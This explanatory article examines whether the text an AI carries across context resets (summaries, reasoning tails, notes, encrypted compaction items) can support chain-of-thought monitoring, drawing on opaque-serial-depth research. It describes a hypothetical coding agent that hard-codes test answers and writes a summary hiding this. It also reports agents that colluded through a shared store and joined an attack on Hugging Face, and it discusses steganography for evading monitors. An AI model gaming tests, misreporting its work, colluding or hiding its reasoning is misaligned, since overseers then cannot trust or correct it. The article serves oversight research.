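# The text that long AI reasoning carries forward, and whether it helps oversight

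## Why the text passed between stretches of reasoning might be a good place to watch

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. For each token, the model runs one computation on all the text so far and adds the new token to the end, then repeats this with the longer text. The context window limits how much text the model can take in. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025) defines it as all the input and output tokens that the model can attend to at once.

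A model can do only a limited amount in one round of computation, so on harder problems it writes out its working before it answers or acts. Researchers call this working the chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to notes on a scratchpad during a long piece of mathematics. The model does a step, writes down the intermediate result and reads it back as input for the next step.

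Other people can read those notes too. A monitor is a person or, more often, a second model that reads a model's reasoning or actions to predict or detect misbehaviour. Typically, one frontier model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that OpenAI already monitors chains of thought to detect reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading the reasoning can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone. A model's monitorability is how well a monitor can detect some property of the model's behaviour from the material the monitor reads.

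### Running out of context

An agent that works for hours writes a lot and reads even more, including files, search results and program output. *Building an internal agent*, a practitioner's account, notes that even a context window of 1,047,576 tokens can fill up, and that the agent must then either give up or shrink its context.

There are reasons to shrink it well before that point. *MEMENTO* (2026) points out that every past token in the window uses the same resources, and that an ordinary reasoning model has not learned to drop any of them. A long context can also make the model worse at its job. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) reports a synthetic test with 64 problems in which a model that kept its whole reasoning trace answered 46.9% correctly. When the trace was cut every 2,048 tokens and the model continued with only the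 original question and a state of at most 256 tokens, accuracy rose to between 70.7% and 87.5%, depending on how the state was made.

Long reasoning increasingly runs in segments, with the context reset between them. The boundary is the moment of the reset, and the carried-over state is whatever the model can still use afterwards from its earlier reasoning, apart from the original task. This state may be the last stretch of raw reasoning, as in the method Delethink, or a summary, or a file of notes. Engineers call replacing a long context with a shorter version "compaction". OpenAI warns that the model risks distraction if too much is carried forward, and that the agent loses coherence if too little is.

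### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the reason to expect something useful in such text. This position paper, with 41 authors from AI companies, institutes and universities, starts from the transformer, the network design that nearly all leading models use.

A transformer is a stack of layers, and it produces each token by passing numbers up the stack once. Each layer can use what lower layers computed for the current token and earlier ones, but not what higher layers computed. Results from the top of the stack can reach the bottom only through the token itself, which the model outputs at the top and reads in at the bottom on its next pass. A transformer can do an enormous amount of work in parallel in a single pass, but steps that depend on one another must happen in sequence, and the number of layers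 limits how many fit in one pass. If a problem needs more sequential steps than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in, using its chain of thought as working memory.

Korbak and colleagues also make a claim about readers: "By default, humans can understand this chain of thought." This claim rests on an observation about training, that models first learn from human writing and tend to keep using words roughly as humans do, whereas the model's need to write something follows from its architecture. They also distinguish the necessity of reasoning in text from the propensity to do so. Models often write out their reasoning on tasks they could do without it, and a monitor can make use of that text, but the architecture does not require them to produce it.

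Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the architectural half of the argument into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that a system can perform without passing through an interpretable point such as readable text. To bound it, they break the network into elementary operations on at most two numbers and count along the longest path. Adding up *n* numbers, for instance, costs about log₂ *n* steps, because the additions can run in pairs. For a transformer with *L* layers, internal vectors of width *D* and a text of *T* tokens, the depth grows in proportion to

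*L* · (log *T* + log *D*).

For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the calculated upper bound on depth is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ *T*, which comes to 11,662 at the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. If a model passed its internal numbers from one thought to the next without tokens in between, its depth would multiply with the number of thoughts. And if a system stored such numbers in a lasting memory, read them, worked on them and wrote them back, *L*, *T* and *D* would no longer limit its depth.

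*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) applies a variant of the same measure to systems whose context resets. It finds that a run of any length has the same depth as a single pass at full context, even if the system compacts its context into textual summaries or stores textual memories along the way. Opaque memories do add depth. But the paper's standard for readable text is permissive. Text qualifies if the model's use of its tokens descends from training on human material, even if later training garbles it. The result therefore shows that earlier reasoning reaches later reasoning through text, but leaves open whether anyone can follow that text.

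The architectural half of the argument has also become less certain. In September 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had built part of its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a design that leaves some of the reasoning steps unexpressed in language (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Hashim observes that, if so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. But its chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear but consider greater depth a plausible contributor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought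 as they grow more intelligent.

### The argument in five premises

Korbak and colleagues wrote about the chain of thought as a whole. The limit on what a model can carry forward is tighter at a boundary between segments of reasoning. A deeper network can do more thinking between two tokens, but if the reset clears its internal activations along with its old text, the extra depth doesn't help it remember. Anything the next segment uses from earlier reasoning must then be in the carried-over state. A monitor at the boundary could read the same few hundred or few thousand tokens that the next segment starts from, which would make the state a good place to watch if five conditions held.

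1. Nothing else gets across the boundary. The text that the monitor reads is the whole of the carried-over state.
2. Later reasoning depends on the content of the state, so that a different text would lead to different work.
3. The state includes what matters for oversight, as well as what the next segment needs.
4. A reader understands the state as the model does.
5. The state is short enough to check well.

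If all five premises hold, someone who reads each state in turn sees all the earlier reasoning that can still affect the work and that bears on whether the work is sound. The premise that each state is short enough to check matters least, because an overseer can in principle handle a longer state with more attention and computing power, whereas no amount of careful reading makes up for a failure of any of the other four.

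None of these claims is safe to assume, including the claim that only the text gets across. *MEMENTO* trains models to replace each block of reasoning with a short summary and then delete the block. But the model computes the summary's cached values while the block is still in view, and keeps them after the block is deleted. Some information from the deleted block therefore reaches later reasoning through the cache as well as through the summary's text.

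The claim that later work depends on the state has better support, at least in places. In the test with 64 problems, three of the methods differed only in the summary of up to 128 tokens that they put before the last stretch of reasoning. The model got 72.9% right with a summary from an untrained summariser, 82.2% with one from a trained summariser, and 87.5% with a statement written by a fixed rule. The size and position of the text did not change, so its content must have made the difference. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) fits the premise less well. In its tests, how long the model gpt-oss could keep up a chain of dependent steps depended most on whether it got its own earlier reasoning back on each turn. The failures continued when the same reasoning was in the model's visible messages instead of its reasoning channel, so having the right words in view was not enough.

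A reader also has more reason to trust text that the model depends on. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) distinguishes text that a model needs to reach its result from text that rationalises a result it could have reached anyway. Models in 2025 reported their steps faithfully when they needed the text, but could not be relied on to do so when they didn't. Schulz adds that a model could need the text but use its tokens to carry thoughts that neither people nor other models can understand. Premise 4, shared understanding, would then fail even though premise 2 still held.

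The shorter the state is, the less complete it can also be. In a 256-token state, each sentence included for an overseer takes up space that could hold one useful to the next segment.

### The case against

The same bottleneck raises the opposite worry, because hidden information would be most useful in a small text that must serve the task. While a model still has its old context, it can look back at anything it worked out earlier and doesn't need to pack it into a particular sentence. After a reset it can't look back, so every token of the text it carries forward becomes valuable. If training rewards the final result, it rewards any wording that helps the next segment, whether or not an outsider can follow it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, much as people's notes to themselves drift into private shorthand.

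Deliberate hiding is the more serious possibility. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that fine-tuning a model to conceal its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, a form of steganography, would eventually work. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offered some reassurance about whether models do this without such training. It reported that models were poor at shaping their own reasoning text on request. But by November OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase this control.

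It is also doubtful how much of that reassurance applies to summaries. A chain of thought is scratch work, which developers often avoid rewarding or punishing directly. But a model writes a summary on instruction and for a purpose, as it does an ordinary answer. Korbak and colleagues trust ordinary answers less because training pushes them to look helpful and harmless.

### A coding agent and its summary

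Suppose a company asks a coding agent for a program that converts customer records from an old format to a new one, and supplies a set of tests. The work takes four segments. In the first, the agent reads the existing code and writes a converter that fails several of the tests. In the second, it finds a file with the expected test outputs. In its chain of thought, it openly reasons that the conversion is difficult and that returning the outputs in this file will make the tests pass. It then changes the program to recognise each test input and return the stored answer, and the tests pass. The context is nearly full, so the agent writes a summary for the next segment, which states only that the tests pass. In the third segment, it starts from the task and that summary, and moves on to the documentation. In the fourth, it reports that the job is done.

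The summary is true, short and in plain English, and the later work depends on it, since passing tests are the agent's reason for moving on to documentation. A monitor that reads the summary finds nothing wrong. Premise 3 fails, because the summary leaves out what matters for oversight. The summary is task-sufficient, meaning that it contains what the next segment needs to finish, if finishing only requires passing the tests. If the program has to convert real records, the summary falls short of that too. In either case it is not oversight-sufficient, because a monitor cannot use it to judge the work done so far.

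Premise 1 is also somewhat doubtful. The program is still on disk, where the agent can open it, so it is as much a part of the carried-over state as the summary is. A monitor might notice the stored answers by reading the code, or more easily by reading the second segment's chain of thought before the reset removed it.

The summary doesn't show why the agent left the shortcut out. The agent may have been hiding it or may have thought it irrelevant to the next job, and it would have written the same line either way. Instructions could have some effect on whether an agent mentions shortcuts. The default summarisation prompt in Inspect, a testing tool from AISI, covers the task overview, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. An agent might well list the file of expected outputs among its discoveries, but the prompt has no heading for shortcuts it has taken.

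## How chunked thinking, summaries and notes carry state forward

The most precise descriptions of what text is carried from one chunk of reasoning to the next come from research on mathematics problems, which aims to let small models think for longer with less compute.

### Keeping the last few thousand tokens

*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called Delethink. The model reasons for a fixed number of tokens, then the system deletes everything except the question and the last stretch of reasoning. The model continues from that text, with no summary of what was deleted.

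Formally, the method changes the decision process in which the model learns. Such a process has states, actions and a rule that leads from one state to the next. In ordinary reasoning the state is the question plus every token written so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the rule adds that token to the end, so the state keeps growing. Delethink uses the same rule within a segment and a different one at the boundary. If *q* is the question and *y*ₗ₋₁ is the text that the model wrote in the previous segment, segment *l* starts from

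*x*ₗ = *q* ⊕ *y*ₗ₋₁[−*m*:]

where ⊕ joins two pieces of text and [−*m*:] picks out the last *m* tokens. "Markovian" is the mathematical word for a process whose future depends only on its present state. Ordinary reasoning is Markovian too, strictly speaking, because its state contains the whole past. What Delethink adds is a fixed limit on the size of the state.

Suppose a segment can hold *C* tokens and the system allows at most *I* segments. The first segment produces up to *C* tokens, and each later one produces up to *C* − *m*, since the carried tokens already take up *m*. The model can therefore think for

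*C* + (*I* − 1)(*C* − *m*)

tokens. In the main experiment *C* was 8K, *m* was 4K and *I* was 5, which gives 24K. Raising the cap to 23 segments gives 96K.

The system also keeps the first hundred tokens of the first segment, because they may contain a plan, and puts them in front of every later segment along with the question. A monitor that read only the tails would miss this part of the carried-over state, though it would need to read it only once. Unlike MEMENTO, the system clears the model's cached values at each boundary and recomputes them from the carried text.

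Aghajohari and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which has a model try a task many times and makes the more successful attempts more likely. They started from R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1. They trained it for 1,000 steps on about 40,000 competition math problems, with eight attempts at each of 128 problems per step. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it reached the right answer within the token limit and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the tail looked like.

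With the same limit of 24K tokens, the model trained with Delethink scored higher on three sets of contest problems than one trained on unbroken reasoning. On science questions and coding, which the training had not covered, it did as well or slightly better. The gap grew when both models were allowed more tokens than in training, because the model trained on unbroken reasoning stopped improving at around its training limit while the Delethink model kept improving up to 128K tokens. After 150 more training steps with the 96K limit, the Delethink model solved 49% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, using 36,000 tokens on average.

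Delethink saves computing power because a transformer compares each new token with every earlier token in view. The total number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, so an unbroken chain of thought that is ten times longer needs about a hundred times as many. Under Delethink it needs about ten times as many, because the segments don't get longer. For thinking that averages 96K tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would occupy one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, for 27 months with unbroken reasoning and 7 months with Delethink. The saving is much smaller at shorter lengths. At the 24K limit, a training step took 215 seconds with Delethink and 248.5 seconds with unbroken reasoning. Below about 30,000 tokens, Delethink needs slightly more arithmetic, because the model processes the carried tokens twice.

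Models could do much of this before being trained for it. Two larger open models, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 30B-A3B, kept most or all of their accuracy under the resets with 16K segments. The end of an ordinary stretch of reasoning apparently contains most of what the next stretch needs, at least in mathematics and science. For three R1-Distill models with 8K segments, cutting the carried-over tail from 7K tokens to 1K barely changed accuracy, though Qwen3 did better with a longer tail on the contest problems and on coding.

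Crosswords were harder, as the researchers had intended. A solver has to remember the grid and all the words found so far, and these may not fit in the tail. On 7×7 puzzles, the two open models did about as well as they did with their full reasoning in view, but on 14×14 puzzles they did worse.

### Writing a summary between segments

InftyThink replaces the raw tail with a summary that the model writes for itself. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *InftyThink*, distinguish a first round, any number of middle rounds and a last round. With *Q* for the question, *R* for a stretch of reasoning, *S* for a summary and *A* for the final answer, and with the model's input to the left of each arrow, they are:

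- first round: *Q* → *R*₁, *S*₁
- middle rounds: *Q*, *S*ᵢ₋₁ → *R*ᵢ, *S*ᵢ
- last round: *Q*, *S*ₙ₋₁ → *R*ₙ, *A*

Each summary replaces the one before it, so the model never sees more than one old summary. The model stops when it writes an answer instead of a summary. If the problem is easy enough for a single round, it writes no summary.

Models had no examples of this format to learn from, so the researchers made some from ordinary reasoning. They took OpenR1-Math, a collection of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics problems, and cut each chain of thought into pieces of at most 4K tokens, always at the end of a sentence or paragraph. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then wrote a summary for each piece. Each round became a separate training example, which turned 220,000 solutions into 333,000 examples. Fine-tuning on these taught a model to produce the reasoning and the summary together.

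After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 44.0% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 32.9% after training on the original unbroken solutions. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, it scored 53.0%, compared with 43.9%. Larger models gained less, and the two largest lost between half a point and a point on the easier MATH500 test.

Yan and colleagues also tried the format on a small model without training it to summarise. They stopped its reasoning at 4K tokens, had a model summarise it and told the small model to continue. Accuracy fell by one to three points on MATH500 and by three to eight on GPQA Diamond, depending on which model wrote the summaries, but it rose on the AIME in two cases out of three. Yan and colleagues think the untrained model loses important information from one round to the next.

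Llama could see all the earlier pieces of reasoning when it wrote the summaries used for training, but the trained model sees only the latest piece and the previous summary when it writes its own. A follow-up paper, *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), argues that such data can teach a model to add details that its input doesn't support. The new version therefore gives the summariser only what the trained model will have. This matters for monitoring too, because an invented step in a summary looks just like a real one.

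### Rewarding the answer at the end

InftyThink taught the format by imitation. InftyThink+ starts in the same way, with summaries of at most 1K tokens, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the whole sequence of rounds. The basic reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In some runs the researchers multiplied this by a term for efficiency,

1 − ((*n* − 1)/*φ*)²

where *n* is the number of rounds used and *φ* is the maximum, which they set at 5. A correct answer in one round then earns 1, in two rounds 0.96, in three 0.84, in four 0.64 and in five 0.36. A wrong answer earns nothing however quickly it comes, so the model can't profit from giving up early.

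Every round in an attempt receives the same reward. Training makes all the text in an attempt more likely if the attempt did better than the average of others at the same problem, and less likely if it did worse. A first summary that helps the model reach the right answer three rounds later therefore gets credit, even though nobody has judged the summary itself.

Training R1-Distill 1.5B with a reward for correctness alone raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 29.5% to 50.9%. With the efficiency term added to the reward, accuracy rose only to 44.0%, but the average reasoning length across four tests fell from about 20,000 tokens to 10,700. Reinforcement learning on unbroken reasoning raised the same model's AIME accuracy from 26.7% to 38.8%.

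The model also learned when to stop and summarise. Forcing it to do so after a fixed 5K tokens lowered its AIME score by 2.5 points. Before reinforcement learning, replacing its summaries with those of another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, raised its AIME score by 2.9 points. Afterwards, the same replacement lowered the score by 2.5 points. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to write better summaries, but it may also have learned to write summaries that suit itself in particular.

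### How much a monitor would have to read

Delethink's tails and InftyThink's summaries both have a fixed maximum size, but monitoring them would take very different amounts of work. Suppose a model thinks for 96,000 tokens, not counting the prompt.

Under Delethink with 8K segments and a 4K tail, the first segment contributes 8K tokens and each later one 4K, so a 96K-token run takes 23 segments. The 4K tail carries over at each of the 22 boundaries, so a monitor that read every tail would read 88K tokens, or 92% of the reasoning.

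Together, the carried states include all of the reasoning except the first 4K tokens and the last 4K. After the first segment, the model writes only 4K new tokens before each reset, and those tokens make up the whole 4K tail that it carries forward. They are dropped at the following reset, so if the model needs something from the first segment in the third, it has to write it out again in the second. The reset limits how long a passage stays available without being repeated, regardless of how important the passage is.

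If the model instead works in 8K-token segments and writes a 500-token summary after each one except the last, it produces 12 segments and 11 summaries. The monitor reads 5,500 tokens, about a seventeenth of the reasoning.

| Method, for 96K tokens of thinking | Segments | Boundaries | Size of each state | Tokens in all states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delethink, 8K segments, 4K tail | 23 | 22 | 4,000 | 88,000 |
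| Delethink, 8K segments, 1K tail | 14 | 13 | 1,000 | 13,000 |
| Summaries, 8K segments | 12 | 11 | 500 | 5,500 |

Bounding the state therefore doesn't always condense the reasoning. A monitor that reads every 4K tail might as well read the whole chain of thought. It could still save effort by reading the tail at only one boundary, such as the one just before a risky action, because the next segment starts from only those 4K tokens. The shorter tail in the second row cuts the reading to 13K tokens, and the R1-Distill models did well with a tail that short, but it is a sample of the reasoning chosen by position. The summaries are much shorter because the model has chosen what to include.

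### What deployed agents keep

An agent at work fills its context with files, search results and program output as well as reasoning, and developers have several ways to shrink all this. Inspect, the testing tool from AISI, offers five, which UK AISI's *Compaction* sets out with their default settings:

- Trim compaction keeps 80% of the conversation and drops the oldest messages.
- Edit compaction removes particular kinds of content. It first clears the model's reasoning from all but the latest turn, and then the results of all but the last three uses of a tool.
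- Summary compaction replaces the conversation with a summary, from the same model or a different one. If there is already a summary, the model summarises only what came after it.
- Native compaction hands the job to the company that provides the model.
- Automatic compaction tries the native kind and falls back on a summary.

By default, Inspect begins compaction when the context is 90% full. Trim and summary compaction keep the system messages and the original input. Developers can also give the agent a memory tool, in which case Inspect warns the agent before compaction so that it can save key decisions, discoveries, file paths and next steps to files. Inspect removes the saved text from the conversation because the agent can reopen the files, so the files also carry state forward.

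Compaction in Inspect changes only what the model sees. The tool keeps every message, so an overseer can still read the reasoning that edit compaction has cleared. Whether a reset destroys evidence or only hides it from the model depends on whether the system saves the full history, which is a separate choice from what state to carry forward.

According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, in the native version Claude writes a summary into a "compaction block" once the input passes a threshold, and on later requests the system drops everything before that block. AWS's *Compaction*, the documentation for Claude on Amazon's cloud service, gives the same steps. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that developers can also request a summary at any time or supply their own summariser. Anthropic labels both of its own versions as beta. Developers who supply their own summariser write the prompt and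 rewrite the history themselves, so they control what the summary should cover and who can read it. Anthropic's *Context editing* covers a separate feature that clears old tool results or old reasoning by rule.

An older compaction feature in Anthropic's software kit, which the company now advises developers to replace, prompted the model to write a summary that would let it resume the task at once, in effect a task-sufficient state. When in doubt, the model was to include whatever "would prevent duplicate work or repeated mistakes". Compaction started at 100,000 tokens by default.

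UK AISI lists only OpenAI and Anthropic as providers whose native compaction Inspect supports. An agent running on one of Google's Gemini models under Inspect's automatic setting would therefore fall back on an ordinary summary.

### Encrypted text and latent state

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, used to carry forward a readable summary. The user typed a command, the model summarised the conversation, and the summary became the input for the next turn. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI replaced this with a service that returns a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one. Codex now calls the service automatically when the context gets too long.

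In its current documentation, OpenAI says that the encrypted item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and calls it "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Other items from the old context may survive alongside it. According to an earlier version of the documentation, which a developer copied into the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the service kept all the user's messages word for word and replaced the assistant's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with the single encrypted item. A customer reading such a state could therefore see all the user's requests but not what the agent had done.

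Encryption and latent state cause different problems. Only someone with the key can read encrypted text. That shuts out customers and any auditor who works from a customer's logs, but OpenAI could decrypt the text and give it to a monitor. A latent state consists of numbers from inside the network, so anyone who decrypted it would still have no text to read. They would need a way to interpret the numbers, or would have to question the model and hope for accurate answers.

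OpenAI has not made clear which of these its compaction item contains. Bolin writes that the item "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation", which could mean that it holds internal numbers or, more loosely, that the model retains information about what happened. Other details suggest that it contains text. In its instructions for starting compaction by hand, OpenAI calls the model's output "the summary". Automatic compaction also saves the definitions of any tools that a developer added along the way, and those are ordinary structured text. These details don't settle the question, because one encrypted item could contain both kinds of material.

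OpenAI has disclosed more about who can decrypt its models' reasoning. Bolin explains that the company's servers can decrypt reasoning from earlier turns when a customer sends it back. They can do this even for customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to store, because the company keeps their decryption key. The servers presumably decrypt compaction items as well, or the model could not use them. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that automated classifiers check the reasoning and actions of Astra-class models in use. It does not mention compaction items, so it is unclear whether a monitor reads them.

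Customers can at least test what an encrypted state contains by asking the model about it. One developer in the forum thread asked about details that had survived only in the encrypted item and reported that the model got them all right. That was a single informal test, and it covered facts the developer already knew to ask about.

Codex can hand parts of a job to subagents, and since early June 2026 it has applied the same kind of encryption to the main agent's instructions to them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. The session history now shows an unreadable string in place of the task description. The change affects the larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, but not the smallest, Luna. OpenAI has not explained the change. Some developers suspect that the company wants to stop rivals from training on the instructions. The Decoder considers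 privacy an equally plausible reason, since encryption lets OpenAI pass intermediate states along without storing readable text on its servers.

Some developers want a readable copy next to the encrypted one. A bug report about Codex asks for this for subagents. For compaction, a proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs that display their work, includes an optional field for an unencrypted summary. The summary should faithfully represent what the agent has kept, but if the real state is encrypted, users cannot directly compare the two.

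### Notes and a searchable past

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced another way for Codex to continue when its context window fills up. OpenAI says that when a model summarizes repeatedly, each summary can lose details, such as why a fix failed or how a component behaves. Astra can instead keep notes across windows without condensing them into a single summary each time. It can also search its earlier windows for requirements or test results missing from its notes.

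The forum thread *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex* describes three parts: the notes and history, a token budget that limits the active context, and a tool called `new_context` that lets Codex start a fresh window. *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the token budget lets the model see how much room it has left, so it can pace itself or compact early. The feature was experimental and off by default at first, but OpenAI said at Astra's launch that it would become the default for the model within weeks.

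Searchable history greatly enlarges the carried-over state to include every old window the model can search, however short its notes are. A monitor that reads only the notes could miss a test result from six windows ago that the model is about to look up. OpenAI describes the searchable history as including earlier messages and tool outputs, but doesn't specify whether the model can also search its old reasoning.

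Searching has one advantage for oversight, which is that the model has to look up anything it uses from an old window, so a log of its searches and their results would show what it retrieved and when. Someone would have to keep that log in a form a monitor can read. The format of the notes is internal to OpenAI, and Vaughan advises developers not to build tools that depend on reading them.

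## When the carried-over text is the only path from past to future

Premise 1 is that the text at the boundary is all that the next segment inherits. Probability theory offers an exact way to put this. Let *q* be the task, *s* the text that the monitor reads at a boundary, *h* everything that happened before the boundary and *f* everything that happens after it. The condition is

P(*f* | *q*, *s*, *h*) = P(*f* | *q*, *s*)

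In statistical terms, the carried-over text screens off the past from the future. Someone who already knew the task and the text could not predict the rest of the run any better by learning what happened earlier in it.

Suppose two copies of the coding agent from the earlier example both write in their summaries that the tests pass, but one wrote a working converter and the other stored the expected answers. If the summary is the only path from past to future, the next segment will go the same way in both runs, apart from chance. The monitor can't tell the runs apart, and neither can the agent, because the copy that took the shortcut no longer knows it did. In practice the summary isn't the only path here, because the program is also on disk. An agent that opens it will find either a converter or a list of answers, and may act differently from then on.

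In Delethink's mathematics experiments, the model has no tools, so the carried-over text is its only link to earlier reasoning. A monitor sees all of that text if it reads the first hundred tokens as well as the tail. InftyThink's summaries are similarly close to being the only link. Agents that work on real computers have many more ways to carry information forward.

### Routes around the text

An agent with tools can leave things outside its context and find them again. It may save a file, change a database, start a program that is still running after the reset, or send a message to another agent. Codex can also search its old context windows. If *e* stands for everything outside the context that the agent can reach, a weaker condition may still hold:

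P(*f* | *q*, *s*, *e*, *h*) = P(*f* | *q*, *s*, *e*)

But a monitor would then have to check *e* as well as *s*, and *e* could be a whole file system or, for an agent with internet access, far more.

In the next segment, the model can use a file, search result or message only after retrieving it, which puts it in the context as text. The monitor therefore doesn't have to read all of this material in advance. If it reads the carried-over state and every later tool result, it will see what the model retrieves when the model does, though not at the boundary between segments.

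Retained caches, latent memories and changes to the model's weights need no such step because they are already inside the network when the segment begins. To test for a leak through a retained cache, a developer could run the next segment many times from the same text. Half of the runs would use the old cache, and the other half would use a cache recomputed from the text alone. A consistent difference between the two sets of runs would mean that the old cache carried information that the text did not.

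### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending to isolate them from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared store outside their contexts. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt was chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

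Some of these agents started two or three days after the first messages. A newly launched agent has no notes or summary from earlier segments, so a monitor at the boundary could have read only the task. The agent's behavior still depended on what others had left in the store. Of the 533 agents active there during the main period of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. Their chains of thought gave a monitor more evidence, because agents who discovered the others often wrote about it with great excitement.

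The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had access to over a thousand transcripts. They did not cover earlier incidents from training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their account, but they state that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### Counting the steps between readable points

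Side channels affect what a model can remember. Opaque serial depth is an attempt to measure how much a model can work out without writing anything down, which is a separate matter.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues borrow the idea of depth from circuit theory, where each elementary operation is called a gate. A function's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes it. They exclude circuits vastly larger than the network, because a table listing the right output for every input would make any function look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, so their figures are upper bounds.

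They work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second layer, each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights all at once (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies its function (1 step), which makes 4.
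- The output unit multiplies (1 step) and adds (2 steps) but applies no function, which makes 3.

The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding more units to a layer would hardly change the depth, because units in the same layer work at the same time.

Someone also has to decide which points in a language model's work count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to do it. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what they find at that point. The other is to look at whether training has mostly pushed what the model writes there towards human language.

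Sheffield and colleagues, working at Redwood Research, chose a version of the second approach that a developer can apply before training a model. Their standard for readable text is permissive, but the developer must not have added tokens whose meanings did not come from human material, or modified the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data, such as an encoding of its own internal numbers. They also treat only the AI models as part of the system, so if an agent writes a program that runs for an hour, none of the program's steps count towards the depth.

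The two groups' figures are not comparable because the groups allow different gates. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of at most 4,490. Redwood Research, in an earlier version of the same work, gets 1,954 by packing two numbers into one gate, merging consecutive operations, and running some operations in parallel.

### What a reset does to depth

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, hidden size *d* (the width of its internal vectors) and a context of *S* tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

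depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a hidden size of 1,152 and a longest context of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. That is within about 1% of the detailed count, although most of this model's layers look at only the last 512 tokens and the formula assumes that they all look at everything.

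Now take a larger model with 60 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, which is 2¹³. With a context of 2²⁰ tokens, or about a million, the depth is

60 × (4 × 13 + 20 + 17) = 60 × 89 = 5,340.

With a context of 8,192 tokens it is

60 × (4 × 13 + 13 + 17) = 60 × 82 = 4,920.

The second context is 128 times shorter, but the depth falls by only 420 steps, or 8%. A model that works in short segments loses much of its memory at each reset, yet it can still do almost as long a chain of hidden computation between any two tokens as before. Frontier models mostly use forms of attention that skip much of the context, so the difference would be even smaller for them.

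Resets have a bigger effect on another quantity that Redwood Research proposes tracking, the total number of calculations in any stretch of processing that doesn't pass through readable text. A model does many hidden calculations in parallel in one pass over a full context, and having 128 times fewer tokens in view cuts the total by a factor of at least 128. Shorter segments therefore limit how much hidden material a model can process at once, even though they barely shorten the longest sequence of hidden steps.

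A textual summary leaves the depth unchanged because every path from the old segment to the new one must pass through the summary's tokens, where the count restarts. But a model that works in 12 segments could also save numbers from its top layer at each boundary and feed them into the bottom layer in the next segment. A path could then go through the network 12 times without passing through a readable token. With segments of 8,192 tokens, each segment has a depth of 4,920, so the total rises to 12 × 4,920 = 59,040, about eleven times the depth of the same model reading a million tokens of unbroken text. Redwood Research reports that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

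This hypothetical memory is still slow compared with latent reasoning, in which a model passes such numbers along at every step. Redwood Research finds slower opaque loops somewhat less concerning, and discusses a looser definition that would ignore those that run only once a day or once a week. It prefers to count them, because a model that repeatedly stores and fetches information that people can't read seems worrying even if it does so slowly.

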